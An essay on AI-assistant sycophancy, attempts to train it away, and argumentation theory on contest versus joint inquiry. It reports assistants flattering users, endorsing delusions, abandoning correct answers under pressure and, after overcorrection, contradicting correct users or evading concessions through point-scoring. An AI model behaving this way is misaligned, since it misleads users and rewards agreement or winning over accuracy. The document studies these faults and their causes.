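# When AI Assistants Argue to Win: Disagreement as Contest and as Joint Inquiry

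## Sycophancy, attempts to correct it, and the question they raise

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, flatter or give in to its user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. An assistant is sycophantic if it praises a weak business plan because the user sounds proud of it, or withdraws a correct answer because the user doubts it. Companies now train their assistants against this tendency. This training raises the question of whether an assistant that learns not to give in may also learn to argue to win, defending its first answer against good objections or quibbling over the wording of someone who is right.

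*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth, honest agreement and changing an answer in light of better evidence do not meet that test. *SWAY* (2026) defines sycophancy causally, by whether the model would have answered differently, given the same content, if the user had taken the opposite side. One conversation can rarely show this, so many experiments ask the same question several times and vary only what the user seems to believe.

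### How assistants come by it

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers from people or other models. In preference training, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called the preference model or reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. The developers then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring answers more often, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people choose agreeable answers over accurate ones often enough, the reward model learns to give agreeable answers high scores.

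The classic evidence of sycophancy in AI assistants comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which studied five assistants that newer models have since replaced. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of human comparisons, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features such as truthfulness and politeness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, but truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour, and no single feature moved the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

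In another experiment, crowd-workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) chose between an answer that convincingly endorsed a misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually picked the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions the average worker picked the sycophantic answer in over 35% of cases. The workers were judging someone else's misconception and could not look anything up, so some may have picked the sycophantic answer because fluent prose misled them, not because they preferred agreement. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' likes and to repeat their errors, but its tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggested hardly changed.

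*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why the same procedure raises one kind of sycophancy and leaves another alone. It treats preference training as a reweighting of the answers a model could already give, in which an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. When a prompt contains a user's false belief, the possible answers can be divided into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Under light training, sycophancy rises if the endorsing answers earn a higher average reward than the correcting ones, and falls if they earn a lower one. Under heavy training, a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest, so comparing the averages is no longer enough to predict the change. Training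 also has little to amplify if the model almost never endorsed the false belief to begin with.

To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled increasing numbers of candidate answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This raised sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and lowered it on the others. So preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, and on most of these prompts it pushed toward correction.

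Researchers disagree about how much of the sycophancy in finished assistants this mechanism explains. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three families of open models at every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, the models are small, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced them through that data. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished two kinds of sycophancy. The first is deferring to a claim made in the question, which every model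 they tested straight after pre-training did. The second is dropping an answer when the user objects without giving a reason or an alternative. This mostly emerged in the later stages, and supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce it.

People's preference for agreement may also be weaker than the older account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared chosen and rejected answers in three preference datasets. The chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. A model could still overgeneralize from such data and learn that agreement is rewarded whether or not the user is right.

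### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Correcting sycophancy became urgent after OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had some 500 million weekly users. Users complained within days. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) that the chatbot praised virtually any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

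OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training. The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the launch. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

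OpenAI used training, not just prompts, to reduce sycophancy in its next main model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model. In early live traffic, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These improvements are large, but the figures don't measure whether the model also began to reject sound corrections, and some users of later ChatGPT models have complained of needless contradiction.

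### The tools of correction

Anti-sycophancy training uses the same methods that produce assistants. In supervised fine-tuning, developers prepare conversations in which a user objects without giving a reason and the assistant keeps its correct answer, and the model learns to imitate them. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better and one as worse. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. What the model learns depends on the pairs. Developers can mark a firm answer as better than a capitulation, mark a graceful correction as better than a stubborn refusal, or include both kinds of pair.

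A more direct method is to add a penalty to the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that subtracts a fixed amount whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty of this form changes the ordinary result of preference training the least. The method requires a detector of agreement, and the model may learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes. The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false. A developer who penalised all agreement, because that is easier to detect, would be rewarding the model for contradicting people who are right.

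Two other tools leave the trained model unchanged. One is a prompt, such as an instruction not to flatter. This takes almost no effort, but OpenAI found that it had a more limited effect than changes in training. The other is steering. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and researchers can record these for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers to the same questions. The average difference gives a direction, which researchers add to or subtract from the activations as the model writes. In SmolLM3, the smallest model that Yang and colleagues studied, steering toward sycophancy raised the model's sycophancy score from 23 to 49.5 out of 100, while steering equally strongly away from it lowered the score only to 16.8.

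### Why a count of yielding is not enough

When a user objects to an answer, the assistant is either right or wrong, and it either holds its answer or yields.

| | The assistant holds | The assistant yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Its answer was right** | The truth survives the objection | A correct answer is lost; this is unsupported yielding if the user gave no evidence |
| **Its answer was wrong** | The error survives the objection | The error goes, if the new answer is correct; this is rational updating if good evidence prompted the change |

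The names of the two kinds of yielding, unsupported yielding and rational updating, follow *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026). The paper measures unsupported yielding only on questions that a model first answered correctly, and rational updating only on questions that it first got wrong.

An invented example shows why both rows matter. Two assistants answer 100 questions, and each gets 70 right. A user then objects to every answer, offering good evidence against the 30 wrong ones and only doubt about the 70 right ones. One assistant is stubborn and keeps all its answers, while the other is discerning and corrects only the 30 wrong ones. A test that counts only correct answers that were abandoned gives both a perfect score of zero, though the stubborn assistant still has 70 answers right and the discerning one now has 100. A test that counts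 every change of answer is worse, because the discerning assistant scores 30 and the stubborn one zero, which makes the stubborn one look less sycophantic.

Real models can differ in much this way. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer. The claim was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the claim 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far more robust when the claim comes from a user, but it barely distinguished a user's claim from a textbook's. Sonnet 5 distinguished them somewhat more, but it deferred to users much too often.

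Yao and colleagues explain how a model can seem to judge objections well when it has only become harder to sway. A model's answer leads each alternative by some margin, and it changes only when an objection shifts the balance by more than that margin. Post-training roughly doubled the margin in some of their models and multiplied it by twenty in others, while accuracy changed much less. A model with a large margin flips less often even if it gives the user's claim the same weight as before, and it is harder to move from wrong answers as well as right ones.

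The table is limited because it sorts cases by the truth, which the assistant does not know at the time. Credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported hunch is sometimes correct. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad therefore judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct.

### Three faults that a correction may bring

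Suppose an assistant attributes Max Bruch's first violin concerto to Tchaikovsky and stands by that answer after the user supplies a reference note naming Bruch. The assistant is refusing to update on a valid correction. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) warned that models trained only to resist may become "impossible to persuade". In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models accepted only 27.4–46.7% of valid corrections after supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy.

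If the user names Bruch from the start and the assistant objects anyway, that is reflexive contradiction, which can occur even when a system has no earlier answer to defend. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this "inappropriate pushback", a strong challenge to a valid claim, but their main measure does not count it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a clear example, in which models judged cases where the user was one of the parties. The instruction not to be sycophantic turned GPT-4.1's bias in the user's favour into a significant bias against the user, while a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, remained overwhelmingly sycophantic.

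Point-scoring concerns how an assistant argues. The assistant might accept that Bruch wrote the concerto and then dwell on the user's misspelling of his name, or describe its own mistake as a reasonable reading of a badly phrased question. Its final answer is correct, so it would pass a test of whether it holds or yields when it should, but its remarks make the user look foolish and don't help settle the disagreement.

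*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the manner of a reply from its substance. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's view, even if it rejects it. A dismissive reply rejects the view with no sign of having considered it, which is close to point-scoring but not the same. The researchers took comments telling people that they had behaved badly and had a model rewrite them more receptively. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored much higher on common measures of "social" sycophancy, which count things like validation and indirectness. In a separate experiment, 200 participants rated receptive versions of human-written comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but receptive versions of model-written comments only 0.13 points higher. A developer who used such a sycophancy measure as a training penalty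 would risk discouraging courtesy along with deference.

Studies of anti-sycophancy training therefore need to test whether it makes a model less willing to update on good evidence, whether it changes how the model disagrees, and whether it leaves users better or worse informed. The last requires experiments with people, because an assistant may fail to get a true point across even if it updates well and argues politely, and a blunt one may sometimes succeed.

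## What argumentation theory says about contest and inquiry

Whether an assistant has argued badly depends partly on what the argument was for. A defence lawyer can properly keep quiet about the weak points of a client's case, but an air-crash investigator shouldn't do the same with awkward evidence. Argumentation theory, the study of how people give and answer reasons, has a standard vocabulary for such differences. The philosopher Douglas Walton introduced it in 1989 and 1990, and developed it with Erik Krabbe in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*. They sorted conversations that involve argument into six types, and described each by its starting situation, the parties' individual goals, and the goal of the conversation as a whole.

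### The six types of dialogue

*Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the 1995 book's table, which is slightly simplified below.

| Type | Starting situation | What each party wants | Aim of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | Conflicting points of view | To persuade the other | To resolve the conflict by argument |
| **Inquiry** | General ignorance | To find a proof or destroy one | Growth of knowledge, and agreement |
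| **Eristic** | Conflict and antagonism | To strike at the other and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional accommodation in the relationship |
| **Negotiation** | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | The best terms for oneself | A deal |
| **Deliberation** | A need to act | To influence the outcome | A decision |
| **Information-seeking** | One party lacks information | To gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread of knowledge |

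These are models of how a conversation ought to go, and real conversations mix them. A user who asks an assistant for the boiling point of ethanol has begun an information-seeking dialogue, and one who wants help choosing between two jobs has begun a deliberation. The last two columns matter because each party's own aim can conflict with the aim they share. In a negotiation, each party wants the best terms for itself, but both want a deal, and someone who pushes too far for better terms loses the deal.

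Persuasion dialogue begins when one person holds a claim that another doubts or denies. Each tries to persuade the other, so it is adversarial, but the method limits what either may do. By Walton's definition in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Anna rationally persuades Ben of a claim if Ben did not accept it before, Anna gives an argument for it, Ben accepts every premise, and the argument is valid by standards they agreed on at the start. Ben must then accept the claim or give a further argument against it. Anna therefore has to find out what Ben already accepts, because she can use only those premises.

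Each party also has duties to the other. A party that makes a claim must defend it when the other side challenges it. Walton's textbook *Informal Logic* adds a duty to give "helpful and honest replies" to the other side's questions, even though the other side will use those replies as premises. But a party to a persuasion dialogue may present only the evidence that helps its own case and leave the other side to find the rest.

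Many such dialogues end without agreement, but Walton thinks they can still be worth having. People who defend a view against someone who rejects it often discover what they were assuming. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) calls this the maieutic function of dialogue, after the Greek word for midwifery, which Socrates used to describe his own questioning.

Inquiry is cooperative from the start. The parties try to prove a statement, disprove it, or show that the available evidence is not enough to settle it. No one has a side, and everyone brings whatever evidence they have, as in the official investigation of an air crash. The standard of proof is high because the parties want to avoid reopening the question later. The computer scientists Black and Hunter built a formal model of inquiry for medicine, where several professionals each know something different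 about a patient. They judged a dialogue by comparing its conclusion with the one a single person would reach if they held all the participants' beliefs. A group will usually fail this demanding test if someone holds back an inconvenient fact.

In an eristic dialogue, each party tries to defeat the other, regardless of what is true. It may be a quarrel, full of personal attacks, or a contest in which each party tries to look like the sharper arguer. The parties still take turns, but few other rules apply. Walton allows that a quarrel can do some good by bringing a hidden grudge into the open, which may help a marriage but is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a calculation is correct.

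Formal debate, which AI researchers have adapted as a training game for models, mixes persuasion with eristic. Debaters aim to convince an audience or a judge and don't need to convince each other. Therefore, as Walton observes in *Informal Logic*, a fallacy or a personal attack is a good move in a debate if it helps to win. Some debates have rules against the worst of these moves, but even then debaters only need to appear to have the better argument.

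### Commitments and when to withdraw them

The types also differ in how they treat a change of mind. In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that each party to a dialogue has a commitment store, the set of statements it has openly accepted. A party adds a statement to its store by asserting or conceding it. *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008) states that a party must defend a commitment if the other side challenges it, and can retract it only under special conditions.

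A commitment differs from a belief, since people can concede things for the sake of argument. Walton identifies people's commitments from what they say and do, without guessing at their state of mind. The idea is convenient for language models because readers can see in the transcript what a model has asserted without having to settle whether it believes anything.

Some commitments, which Walton calls "dark-side" commitments, never appear in the transcript. For instance, a critic might say that a conservative think tank's proposal for a larger public health service conflicts with its unstated commitment to small government. The other party can bring such a commitment into the open by asking about it directly.

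The rules for retraction can be too loose. Hamblin's original game had no way to hold players to their commitments, so a player could answer "no commitment" to every question. Nobody can argue with such a player, who withdraws every premise as soon as someone tries to use it. A sycophantic assistant that drops its answer at the first objection behaves in much the same way. The user gets agreement but loses the chance to test an opinion against a different one. To address this problem, Walton's own formal games include a rule that penalises a player for denying a commitment the player really has. The rule moves the statement into the open part of the commitment store, where the player may be unable to withdraw it at once.

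The rules can also be too strict. In persuasion dialogue, a party should normally be free to retract a commitment, and it must do so immediately if the other side proves the commitment false. A party that may never retract only appears to take part, because it can make arguments but cannot retract in response to the other side's.

A party that never retracts suits inquiry only if it has established what it accepts. Walton describes inquiry in its strictest form as cumulative, meaning that once the parties accept a statement, they normally keep it until the end. This works only because they accept nothing until they have established it. An assistant that has answered a question from memory has not met that condition. If it may never withdraw the answer, the inquiry has to treat an unproved statement as settled and can reach only the conclusions that fit it.

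Walton also places strict inquiry at one end of a spectrum. Where people disagree and the evidence is uncertain, he says, they can still cooperate but must give up some of what they have accepted. Even Black and Hunter, who kept beliefs fixed during a dialogue in their medical model, left the removal of beliefs to be added later. A user and an assistant inquiring together are likely to guess and correct each other, so they need to be able to retract claims as much as people in a persuasion dialogue do.

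### Shifts from one dialogue to another

A dialectical shift is a change from one type of dialogue to another during a conversation. Many shifts are useful. Walton and Macagno describe a homeowner and a builder bargaining over the foundations of a house. The builder suggests a depth of two feet and says the owner should give way this time, since he gave way himself on the roof girders. The owner thinks five feet is more usual, and asks what the government standards say and how deep the foundations of nearby buildings go. The two have moved from negotiation to information-seeking, and once they have the information they can finish the deal.

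Walton's test for an illicit shift is whether the new dialogue helps or hinders the goal of the old one. Asking about building standards helps, but a quarrel that breaks out during wage talks between a union and a company hinders the talks and may bring on a strike. Walton and Macagno add that the parties may also agree to replace the old goal with a new one. A shift is more deceptive when one party changes the goal alone. In their example, a wife offers to cook if her husband will wash the dishes, and he replies, "Why should I?" She has proposed a deal, and he treats it as a thesis that she has to prove.

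In December 1989, John Turner, the leader of the opposition in the Canadian House of Commons, listed the government's broken election promises about a new goods and services tax. He asked why the finance minister did not tax all the lies his party had told in the campaign, since that would eliminate the deficit overnight. Broken promises were a fair subject for the debate, and Walton accepts that a politician's record can be evidence. But nobody could answer the question, so it scored a point without advancing the discussion of the tax, and Walton classes it as a shift to the quarrel.

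The test depends on knowing the goal of the first dialogue, which people seldom announce. Walton and Macagno concede that the types of dialogue alone cannot sort good shifts from bad ones. One also has to know the parties' roles, what they take for granted, and what the setting allows. With an assistant the setting is often fairly clear, because the user usually begins by asking for information or for help with a decision. If the user rejects the answer and the assistant defends it, the two have shifted to persuasion, and the shift is good if it helps the user get accurate information or decide well. The assistant passes this test if it explains its reasons, but will usually fail if it argues about who misread whom, even if its first answer was correct.

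Philosophers have worried about this kind of shift since antiquity. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, two sophists, who were paid teachers of argument, ask a boy named Clinias whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant. He says the wise, and they refute him. He changes his answer, and they refute that too. Socrates then points out that the Greek verb for learning can mean either acquiring knowledge one lacks or using knowledge one has to understand something, so each answer was right in one sense. The sophists had no interest in clearing up the ambiguity because it let them win.

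The word eristic comes from *eris*, the Greek word for strife. Greek philosophers contrasted eristic with dialectic, in which people also ask and answer questions, but to test a view. Aristotle distinguished the two by their goals. In a passage of the *Topics* that Walton and Macagno quote, he says that partners in an argument share an aim, while contestants cannot both reach theirs because only one can win. He blames both the questioner who asks contentious questions and the answerer who will not grant what is obvious or see the point of a question.

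### An average speed, argued in three ways

In an invented example, a user writes that driving at 60 km/h and then at 40 km/h gives an average speed of 50 km/h. The assistant replies that the average is 48 km/h.

Either figure can be right. If the car covers 120 km at each speed, it takes two hours at 60 km/h and three at 40 km/h, so it travels 240 km in five hours and averages 48 km/h. If it drives for one hour at each speed, it travels 100 km in two hours and averages 50 km/h. The user was thinking of an hour at each speed, while the assistant assumed equal distances. Because neither said so, each has a commitment that the other cannot see.

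If the exchange were an eristic dialogue, the assistant might say that 50 is a common beginner's mistake, because one cannot add two speeds and halve the result. The user answers that she drove for an hour at each speed, so that method works here. The assistant replies that she had not mentioned this, that textbooks usually set the problem with equal distances, and that 48 was therefore the correct answer to the question as she wrote it. She says that a competent assistant would have asked. Everything they have said about the trip is true, but they are no longer trying to work out its average speed.

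In the persuasion version, the assistant tries to prove its figure of 48 from premises the user accepts. It describes a car that covers 120 km at each speed and calculates that the full 240 km takes five hours. The user accepts the arithmetic but rejects the premise of equal distances, because her trip was an hour at each speed. Her rejection shows that the two have been answering different questions. The assistant cannot derive 48 from premises she accepts, so it must withdraw 48 as the average for her trip. It can still maintain that 48 is right for equal distances, which she has no reason to deny.

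If the two conduct an inquiry, neither starts out defending a figure. They first ask what would settle the matter, and agree that average speed is total distance divided by total time. The assistant then asks how long the car spent at each speed. This question reveals the two readings, as the user's rejection of the premise did, but before either of them has a position to defend. If the car spends a fraction p of its time at 60 km/h, the average is 40 + 20p. With equal times, p is 1/2 and the average is 50. With equal distances, the faster stretch takes two hours out of every five, so p is 2/5 and the average is 48. If the user cannot remember how she drove, they can conclude that they don't have enough information to determine the average, which neither party argued in the persuasion dialogue.

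The persuasion dialogue reaches the truth almost as well as the inquiry does, though a little more slowly. In the eristic version, the user's first reply also contains the decisive fact, but the assistant uses it only to show that she phrased her question badly. A test that counts changes of answer and has 48 in its answer key would penalize the assistant for correctly accepting 50 after the user explains her trip.

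### Should argument be adversarial?

The example suggests that opposition can be harmless or even useful. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, often meaning different things by "adversarial". *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) separates four meanings. An arguer with an adversarial attitude wants to win, an aim that experimenters can also instruct people to adopt. An arguer who takes an adversarial stance argues for one side, whatever the motive, as a barrister does. An argument has an adversarial function when it sets ideas against each other, as any objection does. It has an adversarial effect because reasons can change people's beliefs whether or not they wanted their beliefs to change.

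The early critics objected mainly to the attitude and the habits that go with it. Janice Moulton wrote in 1983 of an "adversary paradigm" in philosophy. According to Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, she meant that seminars had made refutation the dominant method, so that it crowded out more collaborative ones and came to look like the whole of argument. Moulton also suspected that harsh criticism was driving women away from the profession, according to Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*. This is a strong case against letting one method dominate, but it does not show that refutation is bad in a limited role. Someone who wants to know whether a proof works, for example, still needs another person to try to break it.

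In his 1995 paper "Argument is war and war is hell", Daniel Cohen criticized the use of warlike language to describe argument. People speak of defending positions, of tactics and of victory, and critics think this encourages them to argue as if they were fighting, for instance by preferring petty criticisms that score points. Cohen also asked what winning could mean, since the person who loses an argument is the one who comes away with a better opinion. He suggested other comparisons, such as raising a barn together.

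Scott Aikin, who defends the war and sport metaphors, replied in 2011 that competition can rest on cooperation. Two tennis players can try hard to beat each other only because both keep to the rules and want a proper match. Aikin also described argument as a kind of pacifism, since it settles disputes with words instead of weapons. The comparison with sport answers the charge that opposition must be hostile, but it does not answer Cohen's question about winning, because the purpose of an argument about average speed is to find that speed, not to produce a winner as a tennis match does.

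Trudy Govier took a position between the two in 1999. She agreed with Moulton that hostility, name-calling and dogmatism are not necessary to argument, and called them ancillary adversariality. But she thought some opposition was unavoidable, and called this minimal adversariality. She reasoned that someone who holds a claim thinks it correct, and therefore thinks its denial incorrect and the people who deny it mistaken. In her view, someone who then argues for the claim is also arguing against its denial, which makes those who deny it opponents in this respect.

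The philosopher Phyllis Rooney rejected the last part of this. Someone can be wrong about a claim without being my opponent, because we may both want to know whether the claim is true. Govier has since accepted that the steps are flawed. She now defends the weaker conclusion that anyone who tries to support a claim must deal with the objections to it and deny whatever is incompatible with it. This seems right, but it concerns opposition between statements, so it is no reason to treat the person who raises an objection as a rival. Govier says that a critic who helps to improve an argument is more like an aide.

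Aikin offers another reason to think that opposition is built into argument. People argue for a claim only if someone doubts it or might doubt it, so every argument answers a possible challenge. Catherine Hundleby, another of Govier's critics, replies that people sometimes pool reasons on a question before any of them has a view on it. Stevens and Cohen say they cannot decide whether argument without any objections is conceivable, but they are confident that it is rare and that people reason badly when no one objects.

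Casey distinguishes two ways of being adversaries. In the first, people compete for something that only one of them can have, such as a parking space. True beliefs are not like that, because two people can hold the same one. In the second, one party tries to compel or frustrate the other, as in a fight. Casey argues that all argument is adversarial in this second way, since we cannot choose our beliefs. If Fred gives Bill good evidence that human activity is changing the climate, Bill may be convinced whether he likes it or not.

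The best reply is that this is true of every argument, even friendly ones, so it cannot help anyone tell a contest from a joint inquiry. Bill may also have asked for the evidence. But Casey's point does have a moral consequence, which Stevens and Cohen draw out. Someone who argues to win may change the beliefs of people who agreed to the conversation only because they thought everyone in it was seeking the truth. Most people who ask an assistant a question presumably make that assumption.

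Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby think that arguers should not take sides. In their view, argument exists to improve what people know, so all the participants should share all the tasks, including finding objections to their own ideas. Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*, accept this goal but deny that full cooperation is always the way to reach it. They imagine a couple arguing late at night about whose turn it is to walk the dog in the rain. One of them remembers that her partner got up the night before to chase a raccoon away from the bins. Full cooperation requires her to say so and lose the argument. Stevens and Cohen think cooperation is the right default, but that she may have reasons to depart from it, for instance if her partner regularly uses arguments to get out of chores.

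Stevens and Cohen give three general reasons for allowing arguers to take sides. First, people are biased towards their own opinions and are better at finding flaws in someone else's argument than in their own. Second, some settings depend on fixed roles. A criminal trial, for example, would not work if the defence lawyer helped the prosecution. Third, the other people in the argument may not be cooperating. Only the first reason applies to most conversations about facts. Its account of bias comes from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who hold that opposition improves reasoning provided that the people who disagree also share an interest in the truth. Stevens and Cohen also admit that defending one side can make people want to win even if they did not at first.

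They conclude that people need an "angelic devil's advocate", who looks for flaws in an argument as hard as an enemy would, but does so to help, like a boxer's sparring partner. They doubt that any human being can play the part reliably, since people who take the opposing side tend to become attached to it. An assistant might be better suited to the part in one respect, because it has no reputation of its own to protect in a private conversation. But its training could give it a comparable attachment to its first answer, and it may share the user's errors if both learned from the same kinds of text.

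Other philosophers hold that how adversarial an argument should be depends on the conflict that exists before it starts. Two programmers looking for the same bug want the same result, so if they fight about it they create a conflict that was not there. A landlord and a tenant who disagree over a repair bill already have opposed interests, and insisting that they discuss it as partners only hides this, usually to the advantage of the stronger one. One objection is that people with the same interests can share the same blind spot, and may need someone to argue the other side precisely because they agree. These philosophers can accept that, because they do not count criticism in a common cause as adversarial. The remaining disagreement is largely about what the word "adversarial" means.

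Their view applies fairly directly to assistants. A user and an assistant have no conflicting interests in the average speed of a car, so nothing justifies a fight about it. A company's assistant that is refusing the user a refund represents an opposing interest, and it would mislead the user by presenting the conversation as a joint search for the answer.

### What turns a disagreement into a contest

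Persuasion dialogue is therefore not a fault in itself. An assistant that thinks a user has misread the dose on a medicine label ought to try to change the user's mind. It should not give up because the user is annoyed, and it may repeat its reasons more than once. The user benefits when the assistant defends its answer long enough for her to test it. Although each is trying to persuade the other, both need the correct dose and can still arrive at it.

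The disagreement becomes a contest when one party also wants to be the one who was right, which only one of them can be, and lets this decide what it says. A strong objection from the other side then becomes unwelcome because it is strong. A persuasion dialogue obliges a party to answer such an objection or concede, but a party in a contest looks for a way around it, perhaps by changing the subject or quietly redefining its claim so that it was never wrong. The assistant did this in the eristic version of the average-speed example, where it used three sentences to avoid a concession that would have taken one.

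This can happen even if an assistant has no vanity. If its training rewards it for keeping an answer whether or not the answer is correct, keeping the answer becomes a goal separate from accuracy, and a user's good objection becomes an obstacle. The assistant might simply repeat itself. But if the same training also rewards replies that sound convincing, the assistant has a reason to learn the evasions as well.

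Assistants should probably also meet a stricter standard than that of persuasion dialogue, in which each party may present only the evidence for its own side. This is fair when both sides know the arrangement and can do their own research, but a user who came for information has not agreed to it. If the assistant leaves out an interpretation on which she is right, or a serious study that supports her, because it weakens the case for its first answer, then by Walton's test it has hindered the dialogue she began.

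## Experiments that change the goal of an argument

Psychologists can test whether a wish to win changes an argument by giving people the same question but different instructions. In *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*, Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017) recruited 130 people online and paired each with someone who held opposite views on heated topics such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Each pair discussed three topics in a chat room, spending four minutes on each. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and their task was to outperform their partner. They told the rest that it was highly cooperative and their task was to learn as much as they could from their partner.

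After each topic, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on it, at least one side must be wrong. The average was 4.24 after competitive exchanges and 3.39 after cooperative ones. The gap is half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.50), which means a randomly chosen competitor would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen cooperator about 64% of the time. Another 100 people who rated the same topics without discussing them averaged 4.44, close to the competitors' average, so the difference came from cooperation, which made people less inclined to think the question had a right answer.

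This complicates the view that cooperation is the same as searching for truth. People who inquire together need to think there is something to find out, and if they conclude that neither side can be wrong, they have less reason to keep checking.

To test whether the cooperators only thought it rude to call anyone wrong, Fisher and colleagues asked 250 new people whether the question had an objectively true answer, without mentioning sides. The gap between competitors and cooperators shrank but remained, at 5.33 against 4.85 (d = 0.32). These participants wrote down their position for an exchange that never took place, so nothing a partner said can explain the result. A similar experiment with 213 people also produced a gap (d = 0.30), although the competitors were no more confident of their own views than the cooperators and their essays were no more one-sided. Asking people to answer as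 their opponent would, which might have explained the effect, made no difference to their ratings.

The researchers chose topics that may not have an objective answer. Nobody knows whether cooperation would have the same effect on a dispute about a drug dose. Also, the cooperative instruction was to learn from the other person, which is closer to Walton's information-seeking dialogue than to inquiry. If the researchers had asked each pair to work out which view was right, the ratings might have gone the other way. Even so, the result suggests that an assistant that learns to disagree cooperatively might start telling users that the answer to a question depends on one's point of view when it doesn't.

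### Persuading a classmate or agreeing with one

Education researchers have run similar experiments over several weeks of lessons. In *Deliberation versus Dispute*, Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009) studied about 100 pupils, most of them aged 12, at a school near Tarragona in Spain. The pupils had eight lessons on fuel and climate change, three of which included a dilemma, such as which energy source the city should choose. The researchers paired pupils who disagreed and gave them 15 minutes to talk, asking 31 pupils to convince their partners and 34 to reach a consensus. Another 35 worked alone, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option.

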